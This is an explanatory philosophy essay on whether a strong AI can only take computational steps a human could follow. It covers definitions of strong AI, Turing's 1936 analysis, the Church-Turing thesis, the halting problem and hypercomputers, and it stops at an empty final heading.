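# Whether a strong AI must be limited to the computational steps a human could follow

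## What strong AI means, and what it is to follow a computation

A strong AI is a machine that has a mind, or general intelligence, and does not merely imitate one. Most of the argument about whether strong AI is possible concerns digital computers. Everything a digital computer does is a long series of very simple operations, each of which a patient person could carry out with pencil and paper. One might infer that a strong AI running on a computer can only take steps that a human could follow. Whether this inference is valid depends partly on what "strong AI" means, but more on what "follow" means.

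A pupil can do long division correctly every time without knowing why the method works or having invented it. To divide 952 by 7, the pupil works out how many times 7 goes into 9, writes 1, and has 2 left over. The pupil brings down the 5 to make 25, writes 3, and has 4 left over, then brings down the 2 to make 42 and writes 6, which gives the answer 136.

Logicians call a recipe of this kind an effective procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for one:

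- It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
- Carrying them out without error gives the desired result after a finite number of steps.
- A human being could carry them out, in practice or in principle, with no machinery except paper and pencil.
- Doing so takes no insight or ingenuity.

"Effective" is a technical term here and does not refer to speed. Its definition refers to a human being, which is why the question of what people can follow comes up in the theory of computation.

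An instruction set is a machine's fixed set of basic operations. A program is a particular arrangement of those operations, and it can change while the instruction set stays the same. For the pupil, the instruction set might be comparing, multiplying and subtracting small numbers and copying down a digit. The program is the order in which the pupil does these things, and another arrangement of the same operations would do a different job. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (AI Magazine, 1982), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky makes the same distinction when he describes the popular view of computers, in which engineers design the machine to obey certain simple commands and programmers then write programs out of those commands.

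The substrate is the physical material in which a computation happens. Many philosophers think it is unimportant, and Olson (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, explains why by comparing thinking to timekeeping. Gears, sand, water and electronics can all keep time, provided they change at regular intervals and something counts the changes. Other philosophers deny that thinking is like timekeeping. Architecture is how a cognitive system is organised, which covers its basic operations, its memory, and the way its parts exchange information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* contrasts the usual serial computer, in which one processor can do many kinds of operation but only one at a time, with parallel machines, in which many units act at once and each may be capable of far fewer kinds. Both can be made of silicon, so machines with the same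 substrate can have different architectures.

### Three definitions of strong AI

The philosopher John Searle introduced the contrast between strong and weak AI in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Weak AI was the view that computers are a useful tool for studying the mind, which Searle did not object to. Strong AI was the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story of the kind they used, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate the hamburger, but a person who is asked will answer no, and so would the program. According to Searle, supporters of strong AI claimed that the machine literally understood the story and that its program explained how people understand stories.

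Later philosophers have mostly wanted the first claim without the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines strong AI as the view that some artificial computation is thought, and notes that this is logically independent of computationalism, the thesis that all thought is computation. Olson's version is weaker still. It requires only that programming could produce some mental phenomena, perhaps belief without emotion, and allows that the machine might also need something like perception and action. Searle's own target was stricter, since the program alone had to produce the mental phenomena. In his abstract, he criticizes strong AI because it "is not about machines but about programs".

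Under all of these versions, a machine must have a mind to count as strong AI, however capable it is, and even a very dim mind is enough. Searle argued, with a thought experiment about a person who manipulates Chinese symbols by following rules, that a program by itself can never give a machine a mind.

In much recent writing, "strong AI" refers to ability instead. *Learning to Play* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as machine intelligence that can perform any intellectual task a human can. It notes that people sometimes call this strong AI, while other researchers keep the phrase for conscious machines. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, distinguishes strong AI from AGI. Weak AI is narrower than human intelligence, as in a chess computer or a route planner. Strong AI is closer to human intelligence in its flexibility or generality, and AGI matches or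 exceeds human intelligence across many tasks. List thinks strong AI in this sense is already becoming a reality in chatbots that converse and write on many subjects. One can agree with that and still think, with Searle, that these chatbots have no minds.

The word "human" is a weak point in the ability definition. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools, and because human competence is itself an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. This objection seems right for a mathematical definition, but it matters less here because our question doesn't depend on the exact threshold. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) makes a more important distinction between human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, and human-level intelligence, which only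 gets results as good. The ability definition requires only the results, so it leaves open what sort of steps the machine takes to reach them.

More evidence about what machines can do will probably not lead people to agree on one definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the 2023 dispute over a research team's report of "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. Critics and supporters largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

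A strong AI can also be defined as a machine that can carry out any procedure a human could specify. The closest precedent for this definition is probably the 1955 proposal for the summer project at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, quotes the conjecture behind that project, which was that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The procedural definition differs because it does not mention intelligence, whereas the Dartmouth conjecture is that intelligence has an exact description, which someone would still have to find.

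### Procedures and goals

Because of that omission, every general-purpose computer meets the procedural definition, so the definition fails as it stands. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine of its type when given a description of it. Modern digital computers are physical versions of that machine, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy they can all compute the same things, apart from differences in speed and memory. A home computer from 1985 could carry out any procedure written for it, given enough added memory and time. So could a computer built from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, an example Searle borrows from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Nobody on either side of the debate thinks that a bare computer has a mind. Searle's opponents say that the right program would give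 it one, and the difficulty is finding that program. The ability to carry out any procedure is therefore not enough for strong AI.

Whether it is necessary is less clear, and depends on which of the other two definitions is used. If strong AI means having a mind, the requirement looks too strong. A four-year-old who follows a story has a mind but cannot do long division, and a machine with one fixed program might have a mind too, if machines can have them. If strong AI means general human-level ability, something like the requirement seems right, because people can work through a list of exact instructions. Even then, it matters whether the AI system must have this ability or only the computer running it. The computer might carry out any procedure without error while the system, asked to do a long sum in its own reasoning, loses its place, much as a person does.

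The procedural definition probably appeals to people because they confuse procedures with goals. A procedure specifies what to do at every step, such as writing a particular digit or subtracting, whereas a goal, such as proving a theorem or winning a game, specifies only what would count as success. People can state a goal exactly without knowing how to reach it.

Logic has an example of the difference. An effective procedure can determine whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true in every possible case. The procedure is to write out a table with one row for each combination of true and false, then check every row. With a hundred variables the table has more than 10<sup>30</sup> rows, so for large formulas this works only in principle. If the formulas can also contain "all" and "some", determining whether a given one has a proof is just as exact a goal, but Turing and the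 logician Alonzo Church independently concluded in 1936 that no effective procedure gives the right answer for every such formula.

Someone who defines strong AI by what humans can specify, and finds the definition impressive, is most likely thinking of goals rather than procedures, since an ordinary laptop can already carry out any procedure a person could specify. A machine that could reach any goal a person could specify would outdo every human who has ever lived.

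### Four senses of "follow"

"Follow" is also ambiguous, and this causes at least as much confusion. Following a computation can mean being able to perform each step, being able to complete the whole computation, or understanding why the steps give the result they do. When people say that a computer only follows human instructions, they usually mean that some person specified the computation, that is, wrote it down. The pupil above performs and completes the division of 952 by 7, but may not understand it and did not specify it.

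Writers switch between these senses of "follow" without saying so. When Searle says that "a human will be able to follow the formal principles without understanding anything", he means that the human can perform them. The understanding he denies is specifically understanding of the Chinese symbols, which is different from understanding why the rulebook works. A native speaker of Chinese could read every question and answer that went through Searle's room and still not know why the rules produce good answers.

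Two further cases show how far the senses can differ. The first is a very short program that starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 this takes 10 steps, and from 28 it takes 18, but from 27 it takes 111 and the numbers climb as high as 9,232. Anyone who can multiply by 3 can perform the program. Yet there is no obvious way to tell from the starting number how long a run will be without doing it, and mathematicians tried for decades without success to prove that every starting number reaches 1. During that time, people could perform the program without knowing whether it always finishes, as an effective procedure must.

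The other case is a trained neural network. It consists of a great many numbers, called weights, and a fixed scheme for combining them with the input, mostly by multiplying and adding. Programmers write the scheme and a training program, which sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the outputs improve. The result is a learned procedure, one that the system acquired in training and that no person wrote down. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for each word it produces.

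| | Can a person perform each step? | Can a person complete it? | Do people understand why it works? | Did a person specify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long division | Yes | Yes, for numbers of ordinary length | Yes, with some schooling | Yes |
| Halve, or triple and add 1 | Yes | Yes from 27, no from a large enough start | Each step, but hardly the overall pattern | Yes, without foreseeing its output |
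| Large trained network | Yes | No | Only in part | The training program, but not the learned procedure |

The column for performing never changes, so the difficulty of the individual steps isn't what makes a network hard to understand. In *Future of Science Technology QA November 14 2025 Transcript* (2025), a question session, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram gives an extreme example, a network with random weights. Its raw computation is of the same kind as that of a network trained on pictures of familiar things, and in Wolfram's view equally sophisticated, but humans can't understand it because it resembles nothing that our brains are used to doing.

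The disputed entries are the ones about specifying. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, collected in *All of GregFish's Comments + Replies*, GregFish insists that neural networks "do precisely what they're told". A commenter called TheOtherDave replies that this is not much comfort, because the more flexibly a program builds strategies for reaching a goal in unpredictable surroundings, the harder it is for its author to know what the instructions will make it do. As far as I can tell from the thread, both are right, since GregFish is talking about the code that someone wrote and TheOtherDave about behaviour that nobody wrote or foresaw.

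*(Correction: the last sentence above should begin "Both are right: GregFish is talking about the code that someone wrote", without the garbled clause in between.)*

Whether a strong AI can only take steps a human could follow depends on what "follow" means. If it means that a person specified the steps, the claim is false, because some procedures are learned and nobody wrote them. Weakening this to steps a person could have specified would make the limit exclude nothing, since in principle someone could write down any finite list of numbers, including a model's billions of weights.

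If following a computation means completing it, the claim is again false, and was false long before modern AI. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel, Wolfgang Haken and John Koch proved it in the 1970s with a computer, and parts of the proof are too complex for mathematicians to check without one.

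If following a computation means understanding it, whether a strong AI must be limited to steps a human could follow is an open question. So far, people understand today's networks only in part. Researchers may still find compact explanations for what the networks do, or some learned procedures may have no explanation much shorter than the procedure itself. In that case, a person could inspect every piece of the procedure and never understand the whole.

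If "follow" means perform, the claim is true of digital computers but trivial. It holds for a spreadsheet and would hold for a machine far more intelligent than any human, so it doesn't limit ability. The claim follows from Searle's definition, which makes a strong AI a programmed computer. It doesn't follow from the ability definition, because a machine with general intelligence need not be a digital computer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a machine's basic operations might include some that no unaided human can perform. Even for ordinary computers, the claim is trivial only given Turing's 1936 argument about what a person does when calculating.

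## Turing's argument that a person could perform every step of a program

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated by rote for a living, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that thousands of them worked in business, government and research. That year Turing published an analysis of what such a person does. He wanted to prove that no effective procedure determines which formulas of logic have proofs. Such a proof has to cover every possible procedure, and logicians had not agreed on what counted as one.

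Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, reprints the paper along with the later pieces in which Turing came back to the human computer.

### What a person does when calculating

Turing started from a child's arithmetic book, whose pages are divided into squares that each hold one symbol. People often use both dimensions of the page, as when they line up the columns of a sum, but Turing thought they never had to. He therefore put the squares in a single row on a tape and asked what a person doing a calculation could see, remember and change at any moment.

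Turing allowed the person only finitely many different symbols. With infinitely many, some would differ by an arbitrarily small amount of ink, and nobody could tell them apart. The restriction makes little difference, because a string of existing symbols can be used in place of a new one. For example, any whole number can be written using only the digits 0 to 9.

However, nobody can take in a long string at a glance. To tell apart two long rows of nines that differ in length by one digit, a person has to count the digits or tick them off. So Turing assumed a fixed limit, B, on how many squares the person can observe at once, with further observations needed to see more.

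He also set a limit, L, on the distance between the squares just observed and the next ones. This may be the easiest assumption to doubt, since a mathematician who reads "by Theorem 12" can turn straight to Theorem 12, even if it is many pages back. Turing replied by imagining a paper so long that it contains Theorem 157767733443477. To find that theorem, a reader would have to compare its number with others digit by digit, which takes many small steps rather than one jump.

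Turing also assumed that only finitely many states of mind matter to the calculation. A state of mind is something like "I am carrying a 1". If there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that the person would confuse them. A person who needs to keep track of more can write it on the tape. The state of mind and the symbols in view determine what the person does next. Each simple operation changes at most one symbol or moves the person's attention to a nearby square, and it may also change the state of mind.

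Turing offered a way to do without the term "state of mind", which can make the calculation sound mysterious. The person can stop at any point and forget the work, provided that they leave a note on how to continue. If they do only one step at each sitting, each note must contain enough to perform one step and write the next note. Whatever the state of mind contributed to the calculation is then on paper. A different person could take over at every step, and none of them would need to know what the calculation was for.

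Each assumption about the person corresponds to a feature of what we now call a Turing machine:

| The person | The machine |
|---|---|
| Uses finitely many symbols | Has a finite alphabet |
| Has finitely many relevant states of mind | Has finitely many internal states |
| Observes at most B squares at once | Scans one square at a time |
| Shifts attention by at most L squares | Moves one square left or right |
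| Acts on the state of mind and the symbols in view | Has one rule for each combination of state and symbol |

The machine in Turing's argument at first scans B squares at a time, as the person does, but scanning one at a time is enough. A machine can visit several squares in turn and use its state to record what they held. Copeland explains that two states are enough to record whether the last square held a 0 or a 1.

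All of this describes a person working by rote. Turing did not argue in this paper that mathematicians discover proofs the same way, and his argument does not depend on whether they do.

### A machine that adds one

Adding one to a binary number shows how little such a machine needs. Binary notation uses only the digits 0 and 1, and its columns are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on from the right, so 1011 means 8 + 2 + 1, or 11. To add one, the machine starts at the right-hand end and changes each 1 to 0 until it comes to a 0, then changes that 0 to 1 and stops.

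The machine for this has two working states. In state E it looks for the right-hand end of the number, and in state C it carries. It starts in state E on the leftmost digit. This is its complete table of rules:

| State | Symbol scanned | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0 | Right | E |
| E | 1 | 1 | Right | E |
| E | Blank | Blank | Left | C |
| C | 1 | 0 | Left | C |
| C | 0 | 1 | None | Stop |
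| C | Blank | 1 | None | Stop |

Starting from 1011, the machine takes eight steps. The scanned square is in bold.

| Step | State | Tape before the step | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | **1**011 | Keep the 1, move right |
| 2 | E | 1**0**11 | Keep the 0, move right |
| 3 | E | 10**1**1 | Keep the 1, move right |
| 4 | E | 101**1** | Keep the 1, move right |
| 5 | E | 1011**_** | Move left, change to state C |
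| 6 | C | 101**1** | Write 0, move left |
| 7 | C | 10**1**0 | Write 0, move left |
| 8 | C | 1**0**00 | Write 1, stop |

The tape now reads 1100, which is 8 + 4, or 12. The last rule in the machine's table covers numbers such as 111, where every digit is a 1 and the carry moves past the leftmost digit, giving 1000.

Anyone can follow the six rules with a pencil and a piece of card that hides all but one square. The rules work for every whole number, however long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* treats this as the whole point of the definition, since a finite table can have unlimited results. If Turing had allowed infinite tables, the idea would have been useless, because a machine could then print any sequence of digits by having a separate rule for each digit.

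### One device for every program

The machine above can only add one, and a machine for multiplying would need a different table. Turing avoided needing a new device for each job by writing the table itself on the tape.

Take the rule for state C and symbol 1, which is to write 0, move left and stay in state C. It can be abbreviated to C10LC. With similar codes for the other five rules, the whole table becomes a string of thirty symbols. Now imagine a second machine whose tape holds three things: this string, the number 1011 with a marker beside one of its digits, and a letter for the current state. The second machine repeats a single cycle:

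1. Search the string for the rule that begins with the current state and the marked symbol.
2. Replace the marked symbol with the third symbol of that rule.
3. Move the marker as the fourth symbol directs.
4. Make the fifth symbol the new current state, and stop if it is the code for stopping.

The machine can do jobs other than addition by following the same cycle and the same rules with a different string on its tape. If the other machine has more symbols or states than there are letters available, the code can use several letters for each symbol or state.

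A universal machine is a single fixed device that can run any program. This is possible because a program's table of rules is finite, so it fits on a tape, and because another finite table can describe how to look up a rule and apply it. Turing's own universal machine needs nearly 4,000 instructions when written out without his abbreviations, according to a count that Copeland cites.

In modern terms, the string is the program and the universal machine is the computer. In a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory in London, where he was planning an electronic computer, Turing explained that this would replace the engineering work of building a new machine for each job with the office work of programming a single machine.

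A commercial processor has a richer instruction set than a Turing machine, but this only makes it faster. It can add or multiply two numbers in one operation, which might take a Turing machine hundreds of steps.

### The Church-Turing thesis

Turing claimed that his machines capture everything a human computer can do. This claim is now called the Church-Turing thesis, because Church had made an equivalent one a few months earlier. A function pairs each input with an output, as squaring pairs 4 with 16. The exact thesis is then:

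*If there is an effective procedure for working out the values of a function, some Turing machine computes that function.*

The converse is that if a Turing machine computes a function, there is an effective procedure for working out its values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is easy to establish. The machine's table is already a list of exact instructions that a person can carry out without any insight.

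If the thesis is true, Turing machines can compute everything a human computer can, and if its converse is true, a human computer with unlimited time and paper can compute everything a Turing machine can. The question about strong AI mostly concerns the converse, because the issue is whether a person could perform a machine's steps. Someone who rejects the thesis, perhaps because they suspect that people can follow rules in ways no machine can, could still accept that a person could perform every step of a program.

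The thesis matters because, if it were false, Turing would have left something out of his description of the human computer, and we would have to ask what it was.

Much of the evidence for the thesis is that very different definitions turned out to agree. Church's first definition used a system for calculating by repeatedly substituting expressions for one another. Gödel's 1934 definition used recursion, where equations define a function's later values from its earlier ones. For addition, two equations are enough: *m* + 0 = *m*, and *m* + (*n* + 1) = (*m* + *n*) + 1. To find 3 + 2, one applies the second equation twice and the first once. Neither definition resembles Turing's tape and table, but Church, his student Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that all three define the same functions of whole numbers.

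The logician Emil Post independently arrived at nearly the same definition as Turing. He imagined a worker in an endless row of boxes who could check whether a box was marked, make or erase a mark, and move one box left or right. Post submitted his paper in October 1936, about five months after Turing submitted his. Logicians have since proposed many other definitions, and all have turned out to be equivalent to Turing's. Every function that people have found an effective procedure for has also turned out to be computable by a Turing machine.

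This evidence is strong, but equivalent definitions could all be wrong in the same way. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out such a systematic error. An earlier candidate definition also proved too narrow. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that a person could calculate by rote but that was not primitive recursive. Earlier in the 1920s, one might have hoped that the primitive recursive functions, a simpler class, included everything people could calculate by rote.

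Turing's analysis of the human computer is therefore probably better evidence than the agreement among definitions, because it starts from what a person can do. It seems to have persuaded Gödel, who had called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church wrote in a review that Turing's definition had the advantage of making the connection with the ordinary idea of effectiveness "evident immediately".

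Logicians and philosophers still disagree about whether the thesis can be proved. Turing thought it could not, and said that every possible argument for it was an appeal to intuition. The philosopher Saul Kripke disagreed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argued that a calculation is a kind of deduction, in which each step follows logically from the instructions. If standard logic can express every such deduction, a theorem of Gödel's guarantees that each one has a formal proof, and a Turing machine can find every formal proof. Other logicians have derived versions of the thesis from axioms about computation.

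These proofs are useful because they show exactly which assumptions a proof of the thesis needs. But someone who doubts the thesis can doubt those assumptions, such as Kripke's assumption that standard logic can express every calculation. Turing's view still seems right, though it matters little to the present question.

### Paper machines and a game of chess

In 1950, when electronic computers were new, Turing explained them by comparing them with people. In a paper on whether machines can think, he wrote that a digital computer is meant to do whatever a human computer, a person doing calculations, could do. This person follows fixed rules from a book, may not depart from them, and has unlimited paper.

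Turing then matched the parts of the machine to a person working from a rule book. The store corresponds to the person's paper, including the pages of the rule book. The executive unit performs the individual operations, such as adding. The control ensures that the instructions are followed correctly and in the right order, which a person does through discipline.

One of Turing's sample instructions is 6809430217. The last two digits, 17, are the code for adding. The machine has to add the number in position 6809 of the store to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. A person with numbered boxes on paper would do the same. If the boxes held 25 and 30, the person would rub out the 30 and write 55.

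Some programs also call for random choices. Turing considered a computer with an instruction to throw a die and store the result, which a person could also do. The same applies to present-day language models, which usually choose each word partly at random.

In the 1948 report, Turing had already called the combination of a person and written rules a paper machine. He said that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, "is in effect a universal machine". He meant this practically, because he and the economist David Champernowne designed a chess program that year and had no computer to run it on.

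A person could carry out their program with only arithmetic and patience. In the version Turing later published, the player considers each possible move and each reply, and follows any captures further until none are left. A pawn counts as 1, a knight as 3, a bishop as 3½, a rook as 5 and a queen as 10. The player divides White's total by Black's and prefers moves that lead to a high result. Ties are common, and a second score breaks them. It includes the square root of the number of moves available to each piece, with further points for things like castling and advancing pawns.

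Champernowne's wife, a beginner, played against the program and lost. In Manchester in 1952, Turing worked through the program by hand in a game against a colleague, Alick Glennie. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) gives the time per move as more than half an hour in one place and fifteen to twenty minutes in another. The program lost in 29 moves. On its last move, it took a pawn with its queen, and Glennie's rook then pinned the queen against the king.

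Half a century later, programmers at the software company ChessBase turned Turing's rules into a working program. Its moves differed from his in ten places, and they suspected a bug. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, wrote a separate version that made most of the same departures from Turing's moves. When Friedel asked Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing during the war, Michie advised looking for the errors in Turing's play instead of the program.

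The first move shows what probably happened. Turing moved the king's pawn two squares, but his rules favour moving it one. The longer move scores 0.4 points for advancing the pawn instead of 0.2. It also opens more squares from which an enemy could attack the king, and the penalty for this is the square root of the number of open squares, which is 1.4 instead of 1. The shorter move therefore scores 0.2 points higher. Turing's figure for the move he played was correct, so he seems never to have calculated the shorter one, which any chess player would dismiss at a glance.

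But a paper machine is not allowed to dismiss moves at a glance. Whenever Turing relied on his judgement as a player, he stopped carrying out the program. This is evidence that people are unreliable at following long procedures, not that any step was beyond them. Champernowne admitted that he and Turing had probably made many slips because the arithmetic was so tedious, and the calculation Turing skipped on the first move required only the square root of 1.

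### An artificial neuron on paper

Turing's 1948 report also contains a neural network, and he worked it out on paper. He could do this even though a neural network, unlike a chess program, has many units working at once and gets its behaviour from weights rather than from rules about pawns and kings.

Each unit in Turing's network is either 0 or 1 and receives signals from two units. Its next state is 1 minus the product of those two units' current states. His example has five units, which start as 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Unit 1 receives signals from units 3 and 2, so its next state is 1 − (0 × 1) = 1. Unit 5 receives signals from unit 2 and from itself, so its next state is 1 − (1 × 1) = 0. The same calculation for the other three units puts the network at 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.

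All five units change at the same moment, but a person can work out the new row of numbers one unit at a time, as long as the old row stays in place until the new one is finished. The same method works for any computer that performs many operations at once.

Modern artificial neurons have weights. Suppose a neuron has three inputs, 3, 1 and 2, with weights 0.4, −0.7 and 0.5, and a threshold of 1. Multiply each input by its weight and add the results:

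(3 × 0.4) + (1 × −0.7) + (2 × 0.5) = 1.2 − 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.5

The sum is above the threshold, so the neuron's output is 1. If the second input rises from 1 to 2, its negative weight lowers the sum to 0.8 and the output is 0.

Many current networks use a slightly different last step. Each neuron outputs the amount by which the sum exceeds the threshold, or 0 if it doesn't, so the neuron above would output 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second. Large networks also use more complicated functions, such as exponentials. Computers calculate these to a fixed number of digits with more additions and multiplications, and a person could do the same.

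Turing's units are a special case of neurons with weights. A neuron follows Turing's rule if it has two inputs with weights of −1 each and outputs 1 whenever the weighted sum is at least −1. If both inputs are 1, the sum is −2 and the output is 0. In every other case the output is 1. Engineers call this operation "nand", and one can build every other operation of basic logic from it. Neurons and the circuits of an ordinary computer are therefore much more alike than they look, and each can compute whatever the other can.

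Turing seems never to have simulated a neural network on a computer. Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley were the first to do so, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1954, with at most 128 neurons. Today's networks are much larger and acquire their weights in training, but running and training them still consist of arithmetic of this kind.

### The argument

Turing never set out an argument about strong AI in exactly this form, but his work supports the following one:

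1. A program on a digital computer runs by means of basic operations. The instruction and the contents of a limited number of storage positions determine the result of each operation, except where the program calls for a random choice, which a throw of dice can supply.
2. A person can perform any of these operations by rote with pencil and paper, if necessary by breaking it into smaller acts such as reading a symbol, writing one, or moving to a neighbouring square.
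3. If a computer performs many operations at once, a person can perform them one at a time and get the same results.
4. A strong AI that is a program on a digital computer takes no computational steps other than these.

Therefore, a person could perform each computational step that such an AI takes.

Turing's argument depends mostly on the claim that a person can perform any basic operation, which a sceptic can check. A processor has a finite set of instructions, and its makers publish what each one does, so the sceptic can search the manual for an instruction that a patient person with a pencil couldn't carry out. They will find instructions for copying, comparing, adding and multiplying numbers of fixed length, all of which a person can do by hand.

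The last premise covers only strong AI that runs on a digital computer. The conclusion is that a person could perform each step of the program, which leaves open whether anyone could complete the whole computation.

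## Whether a machine could take steps that no human could

A person can perform any basic operation of a digital computer by rote, but other devices might have different basic operations. For instance, a machine might use an enzyme that binds to one kind of molecule in a mixture, which a person could not do with pencil and paper.

A machine that used enzymes could take a step that no human can, but the example is not very interesting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that although a Turing machine cannot perform an enzyme's operation either, it can calculate what a system of enzymes will do, and so could a person with enough time and paper. The harder question is whether a machine could produce answers that no person could reach by rote, even with unlimited time and paper.

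### Two claims about computation

Copeland (1997), in *The Broad Conception of Computation*, argues that a myth has grown up around Turing's 1936 paper, namely that it established a limit on what machines can compute. Writing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he separates the Church-Turing thesis, which concerns only what people can work out by rote, from what he calls the maximality thesis:

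*If any machine can generate the values of a function, a person can work them out by an effective procedure.*

The evidence for the Church-Turing thesis does not support the maximality thesis, just as facts about how fast people can run don't limit how fast cars can go. The logician Robin Gandy, a student and friend of Turing's, drew much the same distinction in 1980.

People miss the possibility that a machine could take steps no human could, partly because logicians use "computable" and "mechanical" as technical terms for what a person can do by an effective procedure. One textbook describes certain functions as "uncomputable by any past, present, or future real machine". This is true under the textbook's definition of "computable", but it does not exclude a machine that produces the values of those functions in some other way.

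Church, Turing and Post were all trying to define what a person can do by rote, so the agreement among their definitions of computability is evidence only about that. People, including the AI pioneer Allen Newell, have mistaken this agreement for evidence that nobody could describe a more powerful kind of machine.

Even specialists have mistakenly claimed that computers can reproduce mental processes if the Church-Turing thesis is correct. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a philosopher describes finding this claim in his own entry on artificial intelligence in a new encyclopedia.

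Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, disputes Copeland's history. In a 1947 lecture, Turing described "rule of thumb" processes and "machine processes" as synonymous, which sounds like a claim about all machines. Copeland replies that Turing had explained earlier in the lecture that he meant processes his 1936 machines could carry out. Copeland seems to be right. Müller also calls the maximality thesis a straw man, because it covers machines that follow no algorithm at all. That may be a fair defense of the people Copeland criticizes, but a strong AI might not follow an algorithm either, so the maximality thesis is the one that matters here.

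### The halting problem

A machine that went beyond a Turing machine would have to do a task that no Turing machine can do. The standard example is determining whether any given program will ever stop.

The machine for adding one always stops. If we change one rule so that it keeps moving right in state E when it reaches the blank square at the right-hand end, it will move along the blank tape forever. The halting problem is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program stops. Running the program is not enough. If it stops, we find out, but if it is still running after a million steps, it might stop at the next one.

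Suppose that some Turing machine, H, solved the problem. Given the description of any program and an input, H would always print "stops" or "runs forever", and would always be right. A programmer could then use H as part of another program, D, which works like this:

1. D receives the description of a program, P.
2. D uses H to find out whether P would stop if its input were its own description. (A description is just a string of symbols, so it can serve as an input.)
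3. If H prints "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.

When D is given its own description, it loops forever if H prints "stops" and stops if H prints "runs forever". H is wrong in both cases, so no Turing machine can do what we supposed H could do. If the Church-Turing thesis is true, no person can do it by rote either.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician Martin Davis first formulated this problem in the early 1950s, though people usually credit it to Turing.

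A device that solved the halting problem could settle many mathematical problems without searching for a proof. For example, a program can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false, so the device could settle the conjecture by determining whether the program stops.

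The proof does not rule out such a device, because it depends on D being the kind of program that H must classify correctly. If H were not a Turing machine, then D, which contains H, would not be one either, and H would not have to classify it correctly. Copeland and Diane Proudfoot introduced the word "hypercomputer" for a machine that can do more than a human computer could in principle, and researchers have proposed several ways one might work.

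### Oracles and accelerating machines

Turing described the first such machine in his doctoral thesis. An oracle machine is a Turing machine with one additional operation, submitting a question to a black box and receiving the correct answer. If the box answers questions about halting, the machine solves the halting problem. Turing did not explain how the box might work, and Müller notes that he was not proposing a design for a computer. Oracle machines are useful for comparing how hard different unsolvable problems are, but that is no reason to think anyone could build one.

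An accelerating machine is a Turing machine that performs each step in half the time of the previous one. If the first step takes one second, the second takes half a second and the third a quarter. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, the machine completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. To find out whether a program stops, it writes 0 on a particular square of its tape, runs the program, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program stops. After two seconds, the square shows the answer.

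Müller objects that an infinite series of steps has no last step, so the machine's instructions do not determine what is on the square afterwards. The philosopher James Thomson raised a similar difficulty in 1954 when he asked whether a lamp switched on and off infinitely many times in a finite period would be on or off at the end. Paul Benacerraf replied that the description of the switching does not settle this. One could assume that the square keeps its symbol unless the machine changes it, but Müller thinks that such assumptions lead to contradictions in other cases, such as a machine that reports whether the last whole number is odd or even.

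The comparison with Thomson's lamp does not seem decisive. The lamp changes infinitely often, whereas the answer square changes at most once, so it is natural to assume that the square keeps its final symbol.

The physical objection is much stronger. The machine has less than a billionth of a billionth of a second for the 61st step, and in that time light travels only about the width of an atom. E. B. Davies proposed avoiding this problem by having each machine build a smaller and faster copy of itself, which then does the same. His proposal appears consistent with Newton's physics, but he accepted that it is impossible in our universe because matter consists of atoms.

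A more ingenious version uses general relativity. In some solutions to Einstein's equations, a computer can follow a path that gives it infinite time, while an observer follows another path. The observer needs only a finite time to reach a point where any signal from the computer will already have arrived. The computer runs the program and sends a signal if the program stops. If the observer reaches that point without receiving a signal, the program runs forever. The region around a large rotating black hole might have this structure.

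The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* lists the obstacles. Nobody knows whether the universe contains suitable regions, and the nearest black hole of the right kind is probably out of reach. The computer might need unlimited matter for its memory, and a machine meant to run forever will almost certainly break down. Supporters have suggested using many machines that check and repair one another, but this would probably need even more matter.

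Even if one of these machines worked, a person could perform each of its individual steps, such as changing a 0 to a 1. The machine would go beyond people only by completing infinitely many steps.

### Exact weights and random choices

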